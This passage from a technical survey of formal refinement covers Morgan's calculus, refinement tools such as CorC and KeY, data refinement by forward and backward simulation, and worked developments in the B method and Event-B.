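The three accounts also differ on procedures with parameters, where simple textual substitution can destroy refinement. The programs x := 0; y := 1 and y := 1; x := 0 are equivalent. If a procedure call substitutes y for x, the first becomes y := 0; y := 1, which ends with y = 1, and the second becomes y := 1; y := 0, which ends with y = 0. Morgan avoided this problem, known as aliasing, with restricted forms of substitution, but he treated parameters as global variables, which led to an inconsistency elsewhere.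 Cavalcanti, Sampaio and Woodcock report in *Procedures and Recursion in the Refinement Calculus* that Back's treatment is consistent but has no laws for developing procedures, and that Morris's is based directly on Back's. They therefore derived laws in Morgan's style from Back's definitions. A programmer can use Morgan's basic laws as they are, but needs the repaired version for procedures.

### Tools for refinement

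Deriving even a square root program takes about ten steps, and copying long formulas by hand easily introduces errors. Most early tools were interactive. The developer selected a law, and the tool applied it and recorded the side condition. Marsh objected that this reduces programming to applying laws. In his prototype, the developer writes the specification and its replacement as text, in steps of any size, and a program similar to a compiler generates the proof obligations. He conceded that this may require more proofs, because developers have to repeat reasoning that a law would already contain.

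Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Koenig and Leino (2016), in *Programming Language Features for Refinement*, describe how one Dafny module can refine another. For example, an early version of a sorting program may set the variable "pivot" to any value between two bounds, and a later version may replace this with a specific calculation. Dafny then checks only that the new value lies within the bounds, and does not repeat the earlier proofs. Dafny also requires a proof that a suitable value exists, so it checks feasibility immediately, unlike Morgan's calculus.

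Koenig and Leino reported that they had used the features mostly on toy programs, and found that refinement works "more smoothly on paper than in our language". Staging a small change required a new module, and readers could not easily see both the change and the full program. In the more complex examples, they used the features mostly to organise proofs rather than executable code.

A proof assistant can provide stronger assurance about each step. *A Framework for Automated and Certified Refinement Steps* (Griesmayer, Liu and colleagues, 2011) encodes refinement for object-oriented programs in Isabelle. Its tool takes two versions of a program and searches for a series of known rules that leads from one to the other. One example refines a method that may set a field to 2 or 3 into one that sets the field to 1 and then adds 1. Each rule has a matching Isabelle lemma, so a successful search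 yields a proof that Isabelle can check. If the search fails, the refinement may still be valid, but the user has to prove it by hand.

CorC, developed by Tobias Runge and colleagues, is a graphical editor for correctness by construction. It displays a derivation as a tree in which each node contains a statement with its precondition and postcondition. When the developer refines a node, CorC passes the conditions to the new nodes below. It sends the proof obligations to KeY, a verifier for Java programs, and draws a green border around a node once KeY has proved it.

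CorC and KeY use the same prover, so construction can be compared fairly directly with proving finished code. CorC's developers tried both methods on eight textbook algorithms, using the same specifications. KeY proved seven automatically with either method. The exception was binary search, because KeY has difficulty with integer division, which the square-root program also uses. KeY took less time to prove the versions built in CorC. For a pattern-matching algorithm, the time fell from more than 24 minutes to about one minute. Bordis, Cleophas and colleagues later reported in *Re-CorC-ing KeY* that a new version of CorC could prove more methods than KeY could prove in finished code, though it only sometimes reduced the effort.

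### A user study of construction and proving finished code

Runge, Thüm and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing Correctness-by-Construction with Post-Hoc Verification*, tested how well people work with each method, which proof time on a computer does not measure. Their participants were ten students from a software quality course, most of whom had programmed in industry. Each student solved one task in CorC and one in KeY. One task was to find the position of a largest element in an array, and the other was to compute a quotient and remainder without division. The researchers supplied the preconditions and postconditions, and students had 30 minutes per task to write the code and loop invariants. The researchers saved the program at every attempt to verify it, and examined 347 versions.

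| Final result, out of ten programs per tool | KeY | CorC |
|---|---|---|
| Code without defects | 8 | 4 |
| Code with minor defects | 1 | 3 |
| Code with major defects | 1 | 1 |
| Incomplete code | 0 | 2 |
| Invariants and other intermediate conditions without defects | 2 | 3 |
| Fully verified | 2 | 3 |

The students wrote eight correct programs in KeY, where they proved finished code, and four in CorC. Runge and colleagues suggest that KeY's familiar Java syntax helped them, and attribute the two incomplete programs to trouble with CorC's editor. But the students verified three of the four correct programs in CorC and only two of the eight in KeY. The researchers suspect that students using CorC thought more and relied less on trial and error, since they changed their code less often. With so few programs, either difference could be due to chance or to the particular tools.

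The clearest finding for both methods was that students could write the code but not the invariants. Nobody using KeY verified a program at the first attempt, even when the code was correct. One student started with a correct program for finding the largest element and then repeatedly reversed the direction of its array search, although the problem was that the invariant did not state which elements the loop had already examined. Other students also replaced one correct program with another, up to ten times, without finding a strong enough invariant. By contrast, every program with correct intermediate conditions also had correct code.

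Five students said they would use CorC for verification, and four chose KeY. Most preferred CorC for avoiding or fixing defects, because it links each failed proof to a single statement. None complained about having to write the extra conditions. The programs had fewer than ten lines and came with ready-made specifications, so the study cannot show how the methods compare on larger software.

CorC's developers have since also worked on explaining failed proofs. *CbC through Successive Levels of Correctness Guarantees* (Runge, 2023) describes generated tests and counterexamples. For instance, if a program sets f to 0 where f should be the factorial of 0, the output gives the values that break the proof and the correct value of f. Runge had two groups of five experts debug programs with and without the new features, and interviewed them about the benefits. This study compares two versions of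 CorC, so it cannot show whether construction is better than proving finished code.

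## Replacing abstract data with data a computer can use

The square-root derivation didn't need to change its data because its specification already used numbers. Many specifications instead use sets or functions, which the developer must eventually replace with arrays, counters or trees. This is called data refinement. Cavalcanti and colleagues explain why the laws for preconditions and postconditions cannot justify it on their own. If one program works on a set and the other on a sequence, their conditions mention different variables, and the developer needs the gluing invariant to relate them.

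*Proof of correctness of data representations* (Hoare, 1972) gave an early method that uses an invariant for the concrete data and an abstraction function, which maps each concrete value to the abstract value it represents. The developer proves that each concrete operation changes the data in a way that corresponds to the abstract operation. Hoare credited earlier authors and called the paper "little more than my belated understanding and formalisation" of their work.

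### A module that reports a mean

Suppose a module stores readings from an instrument and reports their mean. Users can call the operations Enter and Mean but cannot see the stored data. The specification keeps all the readings in a bag b, which is like a set but can contain the same value more than once. The sum of the readings is Σb, and their number is #b. The implementation stores only a running sum s and a count n.

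| | Abstract module | Concrete module |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | b = ⟦ ⟧, the empty bag | s = 0 and n = 0 |
| Enter a reading r | b := b + ⟦r⟧ | s, n := s + r, n + 1 |
| Precondition of Mean | b ≠ ⟦ ⟧ | n ≠ 0 |
| Result of Mean | Σb / #b | s / n |

The gluing invariant is

s = Σb ∧ n = #b.

A bag and a pair of numbers "match" when they satisfy this condition. After the readings 4, 7 and 7, the abstract module holds ⟦4, 7, 7⟧, the concrete module holds s = 18 and n = 3, and both give a mean of 6.

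The proof has a part for the initial state and a part for each operation:

- **Initial state.** The empty bag has sum 0 and size 0, so it matches s = 0 and n = 0.
- **Enter.** Suppose b matches s and n. The new bag has sum Σb + r, which equals s + r, and size #b + 1, which equals n + 1. So the new states match too.
- **Mean.** If b is not empty, #b is at least 1, so n ≠ 0 and the division is possible. The results agree because s / n = Σb / #b, and neither module changes its data.

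Hoare's original method does not cover this proof, because it requires an abstraction function and none exists here. The pair s = 18 and n = 3 matches ⟦4, 7, 7⟧, ⟦6, 6, 6⟧ and many other bags. In the Vienna Development Method (VDM), which adopted Hoare's approach, the preferred specifications were those in which any two abstract values can be distinguished by some sequence of operations. No sequence of Enter and Mean can distinguish these two bags, so by that standard the specification stores too much. *Data Refinement Refined* (He, Hoare and Sanders, 1986) removed the restriction by allowing any relation between abstract and concrete states. A writer can therefore choose the bag simply because it makes the meaning of "mean" obvious.

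### Forward simulation

One module refines another if every program that uses the first gets only results that the second could have given. De Roever points out in *Data Refinement* that checking this definition directly would take infinitely many proofs, since there are infinitely many programs. Forward simulation, also called downward simulation, replaces these with proofs of one condition on the initial states and two on each operation.

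Let a be an abstract state, c a concrete state and J(a, c) the gluing invariant. Primes mark the states after an operation. The conditions, with the names that *IO-refinement in Z* (1998) gives them, are:

```
initialisation   if c is a concrete initial state,
                 some abstract initial state a has J(a, c)

applicability    if J(a, c) and a satisfies the abstract precondition,
                 then c satisfies the concrete precondition

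correctness      if J(a, c), a satisfies the abstract precondition and
                 the concrete operation can go from c to c′,
                 then the abstract operation can go from a to some a′
                 with J(a′, c′), for the same input and output
```

These conditions are enough because every run of the concrete module has a matching abstract run with the same outputs. Initialisation provides the matching abstract starting state, and correctness provides a matching abstract step for each concrete one. Applicability ensures that the concrete operation works wherever the abstract one does.

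An implementation can easily violate applicability by accident. Suppose the count n is a 16-bit number, which cannot exceed 65,535. Enter has no precondition in the specification, but the concrete version fails on the 65,536th reading. This is the same overflow problem as in the square-root program. The proof of Mean also assumes exact arithmetic, so a floating-point version needs a specification that allows for rounding.

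Violations of correctness often come from a poor gluing invariant. If the invariant were only n = #b, the proof of Enter would still succeed, but the proof of Mean would fail because nothing would link s to the readings. A stronger invariant can fix this. However, no invariant can help if the users also want the median, because the concrete module does not keep enough information to compute it. The readings 4, 7, 7 and the readings 6, 6, 6 both give s = 18 and n = 3, but their medians are 7 and 6.

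All this assumes that an operation may do anything outside its precondition. *Derivation of Z Refinement Proof Rules* (Cooper, Stepney and Woodcock, 2002) mentions another interpretation, in which an operation cannot happen outside its precondition. This interpretation leads to different rules, so a developer has to know which one a method uses.

### A choice made early or late

Forward simulation cannot prove every correct refinement. Consider two modules with the operations Pick and Reveal, which users call in turn. The early module chooses 0 or 1 during Pick, stores it, and outputs it during Reveal. The late module records during Pick only that a user has called Pick, and chooses 0 or 1 during Reveal.

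| | Early module (abstract) | Late module (concrete) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | idle | idle |
| Pick | from idle to 0 or to 1 | from idle to waiting |
| Reveal | from 0 to idle, with output 0; from 1 to idle, with output 1 | from waiting to idle, with output 0 or 1 |

Users of either module call Pick, then Reveal, and receive 0 or 1, so the late module refines the early one. But no gluing invariant satisfies the conditions for forward simulation. Suppose J did. Initialisation would require J to match the two idle states, and correctness for Pick would then require it to match "waiting" with at least one of the early module's states 0 and 1. If "waiting" matches 0, correctness fails for Reveal, because the late module can output 1 from "waiting" but the early module can output only 0 from 0. If "waiting" matches 1, the same argument works with the outputs exchanged. De Roever uses essentially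 this argument to show that forward simulation is incomplete.

Forward simulation is difficult here because the abstract state must be found immediately after Pick, before the late module has made its choice. It easily proves the converse, that the early module refines the late one, by matching "waiting" with both 0 and 1.

Backward simulation, also called upward simulation, starts from the state after an operation and looks for a suitable state before it. Its conditions are:

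```
totality         every concrete state matches at least one abstract state

initialisation   if c is a concrete initial state and J(a, c),
                 then a is an abstract initial state

applicability    if every a that matches c satisfies the abstract
                 precondition, then c satisfies the concrete one

correctness      for such a c, if the concrete operation can go from
                 c to c′ and J(a′, c′), then some a with J(a, c) exists
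                 from which the abstract operation can go to a′,
                 for the same input and output
```

Correctness now has to hold for every abstract state that matches c′, whereas forward simulation needed only one. Without totality, a developer could choose a J that never holds, and correctness would be vacuously true for any two modules.

For the late module, let the idle states match each other, and let "waiting" match both 0 and 1. Totality and initialisation are immediate. Applicability holds because the late module accepts Pick when idle and Reveal when waiting, just as the early one accepts Reveal in both 0 and 1. That leaves correctness for three concrete steps:

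| Step of the late module | Abstract states that match the end | Suitable abstract starting state |
|---|---|---|
| Pick, from idle to waiting | 0 and 1 | idle, from which Pick can reach either |
| Reveal, with output 0 | idle | 0, which matches waiting |
| Reveal, with output 1 | idle | 1, which matches waiting |

So the late module refines the early one. The output is already known when the proof requires a choice between the abstract states 0 and 1. TLA+ users get a similar effect with prophecy variables, which record in advance a choice that the program makes later.

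The problem also arose in an industrial project in the late 1990s, when Cooper and colleagues specified an electronic purse and proved its refinement in full. They found the traditional Z rules insufficient, partly because they assume forward simulation, which did not suit the design. They derived rules for both forward and backward simulation that also let the concrete module's inputs and outputs differ in form from the abstract module's, provided each can be translated on its own, without reference to the state.

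### Why the two methods together are enough

He Jifeng and colleagues proved that forward and backward simulation are jointly complete. If a concrete module refines an abstract one, the refinement can always be proved in two steps using an intermediate module. Backward simulation proves that the intermediate module refines the abstract one, and forward simulation proves that the concrete module refines the intermediate one.

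The intermediate module stores the set of all states that the abstract module could be in. After Pick, the abstract module is in state 0 or state 1, so the intermediate module stores {0, 1}. It is deterministic because it can keep every possibility until it outputs a result. Forward simulation is always sufficient when the abstract side is deterministic, as He and colleagues show. A developer therefore needs backward simulation only when the specification leaves a choice open, and often doesn't need it even then.

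For the theorem, He and colleagues assume that every operation is defined in every state, and that both modules offer the same operations and exchange the same kind of data with the program using them. Backward simulation must also be finitary, which for ordinary states means that each concrete state matches only finitely many abstract ones. Later work on Z extended the simulation rules to operations with preconditions.

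An example shows why finiteness matters. Suppose an abstract module starts with any positive whole number, and each call of Tick reduces it by one. Users can test whether it has reached zero. The concrete module has a single state, Tick does nothing, and the test always returns false. Let the concrete state match every positive number. All the conditions for backward simulation hold, because any positive number could have been one higher before the last Tick. But a loop that calls Tick until the test succeeds will end with the abstract module and run forever with the concrete one. No abstract run matches this endless run, although each finite part of it has a matching abstract run.

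De Roever states the requirements for total correctness in terms of the abstract operations. Unless an operation may fail to terminate, it must have only finitely many possible results from each state. Completeness also requires the abstract module's final step, which hands the results back to the program, to terminate.

Completeness guarantees that suitable gluing invariants exist, but the developer still has to find them. The general construction with sets of states is rarely convenient, and a much simpler relation was enough in the example.

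### Calculating the concrete program

Simulation checks a concrete module that somebody has already designed. Morgan and colleagues developed a way to calculate the concrete program from the abstract one, once the developer has chosen the concrete variables and the gluing invariant. If a stands for the abstract variables, c for the concrete ones and x for variables that stay the same, then a, x : [pre, post] becomes

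c, x : [there is an a with J ∧ pre, there is an a with J ∧ post].

To apply this to Enter, let B be the value of the bag before the operation. Like k in the loop law, B appears only in the development and not in the code. The abstract operation is b : [b = B, b = B + ⟦r⟧]. In the calculated version, b has a known value in each condition, so the one-point rule removes it. This leaves

s, n : [s = ΣB ∧ n = #B, s = ΣB + r ∧ n = #B + 1],

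and the assignment law gives s, n := s + r, n + 1. The developer did not have to guess this assignment, as they would have for a proof by simulation. Morgan and colleagues also proved that the calculated specification is the most general one for the chosen gluing invariant. Any other program that is correct for that invariant refines it, so calculation rules out no designs.

The calculation is easiest when each concrete state stands for a single abstract state, because the developer can then substitute one for the other. For example, an array t of four true-or-false values can represent the pool of numbers from the Z specification, with free as the set of positions where t is true. The precondition n ∉ free becomes "t[n] is false". The postcondition free = free₀ ∪ {n} requires t[n] to become true and the other entries to stay the same, so the assignment t[n] := true satisfies it.

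Initial states also follow by calculation, and the result can be surprising. In the version of the mean module that Morgan and colleagues use, the bag is arbitrary at the start and users call an operation Clear before entering readings. The calculation requires that s = 0 whenever n = 0. This matters because Clear might save time by doing nothing when the bag is already empty, which in the concrete module means when n = 0, rather than always setting both variables to zero. If the module started with s = 1 and n = 0, this faster Clear would leave the 1 in place, and after a single reading of 6 the module would report a mean of 7.

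Calculation has the same limits as forward simulation, to which it corresponds. For the early and late modules, the calculated Reveal would have to be certain of giving 0 and also certain of giving 1, which no program can do. Some correct steps also cause trouble when the developer treats each command separately. Morgan and colleagues describe a loop that takes an arbitrary element x from a bag, adds it to a total and records it as done. The concrete loop goes through an array p with an index n, so "record x as done" should become n := n + 1. This is correct only if p[n] = x, a condition that the abstract variables cannot express. The solution is to write a guarded command, which is a miracle when its guard is false:

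n ≠ N ∧ p[n] = x → n := n + 1

N is the length of the array. The command x := p[n] comes earlier in the same pass, so the developer can prove that the guard is always true and delete it.

Morgan and colleagues admit that in their approach "the proofs have moved rather than disappeared". The developer still has to simplify the calculated conditions and find code for them. In larger refinements, the conditions can be "fearsome collections of formulae" about data structures that lack a good supporting theory. Morgan and colleagues compare working with such formulae to programming in machine code.

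Changing the data gradually can keep the formulas manageable. De Roever describes a method by John Reynolds in which the module temporarily stores the old and new data together. For the mean, Enter would update b, s and n, and the developer would then replace Σb / #b with s / n. After that, b affects nothing except its own later values, so the developer can delete it. De Roever reports a theorem that every such step is a case of forward simulation.

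Simulation is the more natural choice when the concrete data structure is already known. A developer who wants to store a set in a balanced search tree will usually take the tree's operations from a textbook, and only needs to prove that they match the operations on sets. *Isabelle Collections Framework* (Lammich and Lochbihler, 2013) provides a library with reusable proofs of this kind for the proof assistant Isabelle. Users can write an algorithm with sets, refine the sets to structures such as red-black trees, and generate code in Haskell, SML or OCaml.

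## Developing a software component with the B method

The B method uses one notation for specification, algorithm design and data refinement, and its tools generate the proof obligations for each step. Jean-Raymond Abrial created it in the 1980s, after his work on Z, and described it in *The B-Book* (1996). A developer starts with an abstract machine, which specifies a component's data and operations. Refinements may follow, and the last one, called the implementation, contains only constructs that a translator can convert to a language such as Ada or C.

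### The abstract machine

The machine below specifies the number pool from the Z example, but it stores the numbers on loan instead of the free ones. A minus sign between sets means set difference, and || joins simultaneous assignments.

```
MACHINE Pool
VARIABLES used
INVARIANT used ⊆ 1..4
INITIALISATION used := ∅
OPERATIONS
  n ← allocate =
    PRE used ≠ 1..4 THEN
      ANY x WHERE x ∈ 1..4 ∧ x ∉ used THEN
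        n := x || used := used ∪ {x}
      END
    END;
  return(n) =
    PRE n ∈ used THEN used := used − {n} END
END
```

A Z operation preserves the invariant by definition because its schema includes the invariant for the resulting state. The writer then calculates the precondition. In B, the writer states the precondition and has to prove that the operation preserves the invariant.

### Generalised substitutions

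Abrial extended the substitution rule for assignments to all commands, which he called generalised substitutions. He wrote [S]R for the weakest precondition of S with respect to R. The definitions below come from the *B Language Reference Manual* by ClearSy, the French company that maintains Atelier B, the main tool for the method. *B Method* (Franceschino, 2017) lists where a developer may use each form of substitution.

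| Substitution S | [S]R | Machine | Refinement | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x := E | R with E in place of x | yes | yes | yes |
| PRE P THEN S₁ END | P ∧ [S₁]R | yes | yes | no |
| IF P THEN S₁ ELSE S₂ END | (P ⇒ [S₁]R) ∧ (¬P ⇒ [S₂]R) | yes | yes | yes |
| CHOICE S₁ OR S₂ END | [S₁]R ∧ [S₂]R | yes | yes | no |
| SELECT P THEN S₁ END | P ⇒ [S₁]R | yes | yes | no |
| ANY x WHERE P THEN S₁ END | for all x, P ⇒ [S₁]R | yes | yes | no |
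| S₁ ; S₂ | [S₁][S₂]R | no | yes | yes |
| WHILE | uses an invariant and a variant | no | no | yes |

PRE and SELECT differ when P is false. PRE then guarantees nothing, so the caller is responsible for making P true. SELECT with a false P is a miracle in Morgan's sense.

### Proving that the invariant holds

The initialisation must establish the invariant. Here that means ∅ ⊆ 1..4, which is true. For an operation with precondition P and body S, the obligation is

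I ∧ P ⇒ [S]I,

where I is the invariant. For allocate, the definition of ANY turns this into

used ⊆ 1..4 ∧ used ≠ 1..4 ⇒ for all x, (x ∈ 1..4 ∧ x ∉ used ⇒ used ∪ {x} ⊆ 1..4).

This holds because adding a member of 1..4 to a subset of 1..4 gives another subset of 1..4. The proof doesn't use the condition used ≠ 1..4, so a developer who forgot that precondition could still prove the invariant and would run into trouble only in the next step.

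### Choosing the smallest free number

The first refinement keeps the set but settles which number a user receives:

```
REFINEMENT Pool_r
REFINES Pool
VARIABLES used
INITIALISATION used := ∅
OPERATIONS
  n ← allocate =
    LET x BE x = min(1..4 − used) IN
      n := x || used := used ∪ {x}
    END;
  return(n) = BEGIN used := used − {n} END
END
```

Potet and Rouzaud, in *Composition and Refinement in the B-Method*, give the obligation for refining an operation. Let P and S be the precondition and body of the abstract operation, Q and T those of the concrete one, I the abstract invariant and J the gluing invariant. Then the developer must prove

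I ∧ J ∧ P ⇒ Q ∧ [T]¬[S]¬J.

If the concrete operation has no PRE, as here, Q is simply "true". The rest is easiest to read from the inside out:

```
[S]¬J         S is certain to end in a state that does not match
¬[S]¬J        S can end in a state that matches
[T]¬[S]¬J     whatever T does, S can do something that matches
```

This is the correctness condition of forward simulation. The condition [T][S]J would be too strict, because it would require every result of S to match. When 2 is on loan, the abstract operation may return 1, 3 or 4 and the concrete one returns 1, so only one abstract result matches. The initialisations have a similar obligation, without the hypotheses about earlier states.

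To prove the obligation for allocate, we need separate names for the concrete variables, so let u be the concrete copy of used and m the concrete output. Since the refinement keeps the variable's name, J is u = used before the operation. Afterwards, the outputs must agree too, so J becomes u = used ∧ m = n. Let s be min(1..4 − u), the number the refinement picks.

By the definition of ANY, ¬[S]¬J means

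there is an x with x ∈ 1..4, x ∉ used, u = used ∪ {x} and m = x.

The concrete operation T sets m to s and adds s to u. Substituting these values gives

there is an x with x ∈ 1..4, x ∉ used, u ∪ {s} = used ∪ {x} and s = x.

The last equation fixes x, so the one-point rule leaves three conditions:

s ∈ 1..4, s ∉ used and u ∪ {s} = used ∪ {s}.

The equation between the sets follows from u = used. The other two conditions hold because s is the smallest member of 1..4 − used. Such a member exists because used is a subset of 1..4 and, by the precondition, is not the whole of 1..4.

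The minimum of an empty set is undefined, so Atelier B also generates a well-definedness obligation for the expression min(1..4 − used). The developer could not prove this obligation without the precondition in the abstract machine.

### The implementation

The last step replaces the set with an array of four truth values. Under the gluing invariant, a number is on loan exactly when its entry is TRUE.

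```
IMPLEMENTATION Pool_i
REFINES Pool_r
CONCRETE_VARIABLES tab
INVARIANT tab ∈ 1..4 → BOOL ∧
          used = {i | i ∈ 1..4 ∧ tab(i) = TRUE}
INITIALISATION tab := (1..4) × {FALSE}
OPERATIONS
  n ← allocate =
    VAR k, b IN
      k := 1;  b := tab(1);
      WHILE b = TRUE DO
        k := k + 1;  b := tab(k)
      INVARIANT k ∈ 1..4 ∧ b = tab(k) ∧
                for all i in 1..k−1, tab(i) = TRUE
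      VARIANT 4 − k
      END;
      tab(k) := TRUE;  n := k
    END;
  return(n) = BEGIN tab(n) := FALSE END
END
```

The main danger is that k could exceed 4. Suppose the loop body runs with k = 4. Then b is TRUE, so tab(4) is TRUE, and by the loop invariant the first three entries are TRUE as well. All four numbers would be on loan, which contradicts the precondition of allocate. So k is at most 3 whenever the body starts, and adding 1 keeps it in range. When the loop stops, tab(k) is FALSE and every earlier entry is TRUE, so k is the smallest free number, as the refinement requires.

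Proof alone does not make the text translatable. According to *Refining interfaces* (2009), an implementation also has to pass a "B0 check", which verifies that its constructs suit the chosen code generator. A translation of allocate into C could look like this:

```
static bool tab[4];          /* all false at the start */

int allocate(void) {
    int k = 1;
    bool b = tab[0];
    while (b) { k = k + 1;  b = tab[k - 1]; }
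    tab[k - 1] = true;
    return k;
}
```

### Proving a large program in parts

An implementation can import other machines and call their operations. Suppose a component called Desk must handle requests when the pool is empty. Its implementation imports Pool and keeps a counter, left, with the invariant left = 4 − card(used), where card(used) is the number of elements in used.

```
ok, n ← request =
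  IF left > 0 THEN
    n ← allocate;  left := left − 1;  ok := TRUE
  ELSE
    n := 1;  ok := FALSE
  END
```

The call creates an obligation to prove the precondition of allocate, used ≠ 1..4. This holds if left > 0, because fewer than four numbers are then on loan. The proof that the counter stays correct uses only the abstract machine Pool, which guarantees that one unused number joins the set. Another team can develop the array separately, or replace it later, without affecting the proofs about Desk.

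This works because B limits access to shared data. The importing component can change Pool's variables only by calling its operations, and a project may import each machine only once. Other components may "see" Pool, which lets them read its variables but not change them.

Potet and Rouzaud show that even these restrictions do not guarantee a correct program. Their example came from P. Behm of the train-control company Matra Transport International. A component reads a variable, calls an operation specified as doing nothing, reads the variable again and reports whether the two values are equal. The developer can prove that the answer is always "true". But the implementation of the do-nothing operation calls another machine, whose implementation imports the machine that owns the variable and changes the variable's value. This implementation of the do-nothing operation can also be proved correct,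 because the specification "do nothing" covers only the variables of its own machine. Every component is correct on its own, but the assembled program reports "false". The rules in *The B-Book* about which components may import or see each other did not exclude this, so Potet and Rouzaud proposed stricter ones, based on the graph of dependencies between components.

### What Atelier B proves automatically

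Atelier B checks the types in a component, generates its proof obligations and passes them to a prover with more than 2,500 built-in rules. *The Atelier B Proof System and Its Improvements* (Lecomte, 2018) demonstrates the process on a small resource-management machine with 30 obligations. The user can run the prover at four levels of effort, called forces 0 to 3. Force 0 proved 24 obligations and force 2 proved four more, while forces 1 and 3 proved no others.

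Lecomte proved the other two interactively. For one, he searched for relevant hypotheses and ran the main prover, which split the proof into two cases depending on whether a resource was available. A second prover, for formulas with few hypotheses, then completed the proof. He saved the commands, and the same sequence also proved the last obligation. Saving proofs is useful because developers often change their models and then need to replay the old proofs.

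Irrelevant hypotheses are a common difficulty in proof. If a component uses one constant from another machine, its proof obligations include the properties of all that machine's constants, according to *Interfacing Automatic Proof Agents in Atelier B* (2017). Lecomte gives an example from metro software in which a proof obligation has 1,380 hypotheses, although the goal is only that a value fits into a 32-bit integer.

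If nothing else works, users can add their own proof rules. Franceschino points out that the prover has "no safe core", so a user could add a rule that turns every formula into "true". Atelier B can prove many added rules automatically, and people have to check the rest.

### When an obligation remains unproved

A failed proof may mean that the model is wrong, that an invariant is missing or that the prover is too weak. *BARReL* (Bergeron and Trélat, 2026) notes that the same error message appears whether a premise is missing or the search has failed. However, Atelier B links each obligation to the parts of the model that produced it, so the developer at least knows where to start looking.

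A practical test is to look for values that make the hypotheses true and the goal false. Suppose the developer of the pool forgets the assignment tab(k) := TRUE. After the first allocation, the set used should contain 1, but all four entries are still FALSE. This state can occur when the program runs, so the program is wrong.

Now suppose the assignment is there, but the loop invariant lacks the condition on the entries before k. The developer can no longer prove that k stays within 1..4. The values k = 4, tab(4) = TRUE and tab(1) = FALSE are a counterexample, but the loop can never reach them because it would have stopped at k = 1. The program is correct, but the developer needs to strengthen the invariant to prove it.

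If no counterexample exists, a person has to help the prover. For example, if the prover fails to show that setting tab(k) to TRUE adds exactly k to the set the array represents, the person can split the proof into the cases i = k and i ≠ k.

Bicarregui and Matthews (1999), in *Proof and Refutation in Formal Software Development*, report that some unprovable obligations are easy to recognise because none of the hypotheses could justify the goal. This typically means that an operation needs a stronger precondition. In their example of a less obvious design error, users can add an element to a set, remove an arbitrary one or ask for any element. The refinement remembers the last element added and returns it when a user asks for any element. The prover discharged seven of the nine refinement obligations, and inspection showed that one of the other two was false, because the remembered element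 may no longer be in the set. Bicarregui and Matthews suggest using a program that searches for small counterexamples, although theirs became impractical beyond about ten elements.

### What remains to be trusted

When Atelier B marks every obligation as proved, that result is only as reliable as its prover. Bergeron and Trélat found two ways to make the prover accept false statements. In one, a B machine asserts that some integer is not an integer. The user proposes min(∅) as an example, and the prover accepts the proof even though the empty set has no minimum. The other uses a faulty built-in rule. Both examples show that the prover does not check everything, though neither shows that an industrial project has relied on a false proof. Bergeron and Trélat's own tool translates the obligations into Lean, which checks each proof with a small core program and would require evidence that the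 minimum exists. Users still have to trust that core, the translation and Atelier B's obligation generator.

Contradictory hypotheses are dangerous even with a perfect prover, because anything can be proved from them. Lecomte describes a project in which the stated properties of a constant made the same entry both TRUE and FALSE. Developers using B normally find such a contradiction when they have to give the constant a value in the implementation. This constant was an infinite function, so the team used an unproved rule and a proof on paper, which Lecomte wrote and two other experts read. An independent assessor found the contradiction. *Existence Proof Obligations for Constraints, Properties and Invariants in Atelier B* (Ruíz Barradas, Burdy and Déharbe, 2020) describes additional obligations that require developers to prove, as soon as they state the properties, that suitable values exist.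 With these, a team would find such errors before building several refinements on top of them.

The proofs also do not extend beyond the B text. C numbers array entries from 0, so the translator must turn tab(k) into tab[k − 1], and a mistake in this step would break a correct program. The compiler can also introduce errors, and a hardware fault can change a value in memory. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020), in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, stress that even software developed with B cannot meet the highest railway safety level by itself. They describe a platform that translates each program through two different chains and runs the results on redundant hardware. This gives some protection against a fault in one translator or processor, but none against a mistake in the specification, which both versions share.

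Most B components also work alongside hand-written code, for example to read a sensor. If the B program calls that code, a machine can specify what the code should do, but nobody has proved that the code meets the specification. Calls from hand-written code into B code are just as risky. The C version of allocate does not check for an empty pool, because developers must prove that a number is free for every call written in B. If hand-written code calls allocate without checking and the pool is empty, the loop reads past the end of the array.

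## Modelling a whole system with Event-B

A component developed in B relies on its callers to satisfy its preconditions. Many systems also depend on things that never call an operation, such as drivers, trains and sensors. Event-B, which Abrial derived from B, lets a developer model the software together with its surroundings.

Abrial (2000), in *Guidelines to Formal System Studies*, looked at the decisions engineers make before anyone specifies the individual parts of a system. Engineers mostly based these decisions on experience with the previous system, and sometimes ran simulations. Abrial proposed writing the simulation model in mathematics and proving that it behaves correctly, instead of watching sample runs. He wanted the model to be closed, meaning it includes the equipment and people as well as the software.

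A whole system has no obvious input and output from which to start a specification. Abrial advised modellers to imagine observing the system from high above, where only a few large movements are visible, and then to descend and describe more at each level. He called this the "parachute paradigm".

### Events instead of operations

An event consists of a guard and an action, and nothing calls it. It can occur only while its guard is true, and even then it need not. If several events have true guards, any one of them may occur next, but two events never occur at once.

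Abrial (2018) points out in *On B and Event-B* that, during refinement, a developer can only weaken a precondition but can only strengthen a guard. An implementation may require less of its callers than the specification did. But a guard describes when an event can happen, and the refined model may only do what the abstract model could do. The developer can therefore start with events that are possible at almost any time and add realistic conditions later.

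Refinement can also add events. In B the list of operations is fixed, but Event-B adopted a more flexible rule from Action Systems, an earlier formalism by Back and Reino Kurki-Suonio. A new event represents something that was already happening but that the abstract model had no variables to show. A refinement can also split one event into several or merge several into one, according to *Event-B and Rodin* by Butler, Salehi Fathabadi and Silva.

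Event-B has no loops, conditionals or sequences of commands. This makes the proof obligations simpler than in B, but generating code is harder.

### Counting the cars

Abrial's best-known teaching example comes from a draft textbook chapter, *Controlling Cars on a Bridge*. A narrow bridge connects the mainland to an island. Cars may cross in only one direction at a time, and at most d cars may be on the bridge and island combined. The finished system has a traffic light at each end of the bridge and sensors that detect cars entering and leaving it.

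The first model leaves out the equipment and does not distinguish the bridge from the island. Its only variable is n, the number of cars that have left the mainland. The invariant is that n is a natural number and n ≤ d.

```
ML_out   when n < d  then n := n + 1  end     (a car leaves the mainland)
ML_in    when 0 < n  then n := n − 1  end     (a car returns to it)
```

The chapter first presents these events without guards, and two of the four invariant proofs fail. n + 1 ≤ d does not follow from n ≤ d, and n − 1 might be negative. The missing hypotheses, n < d and 0 < n, become the guards. The other two proofs remain valid, because an extra hypothesis never invalidates a proof.

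The system should also never get stuck, so at least one guard must always be true. The proof of this fails if d = 0, since no car could leave the mainland. The chapter therefore adds the condition d > 0, which the original requirements omitted.

### Adding the bridge

The second model replaces n with three variables: a for cars on the bridge heading to the island, b for cars on the island, and c for cars on the bridge heading back. The gluing invariant is a + b + c = n. Another invariant, a = 0 or c = 0, expresses the one-way rule.

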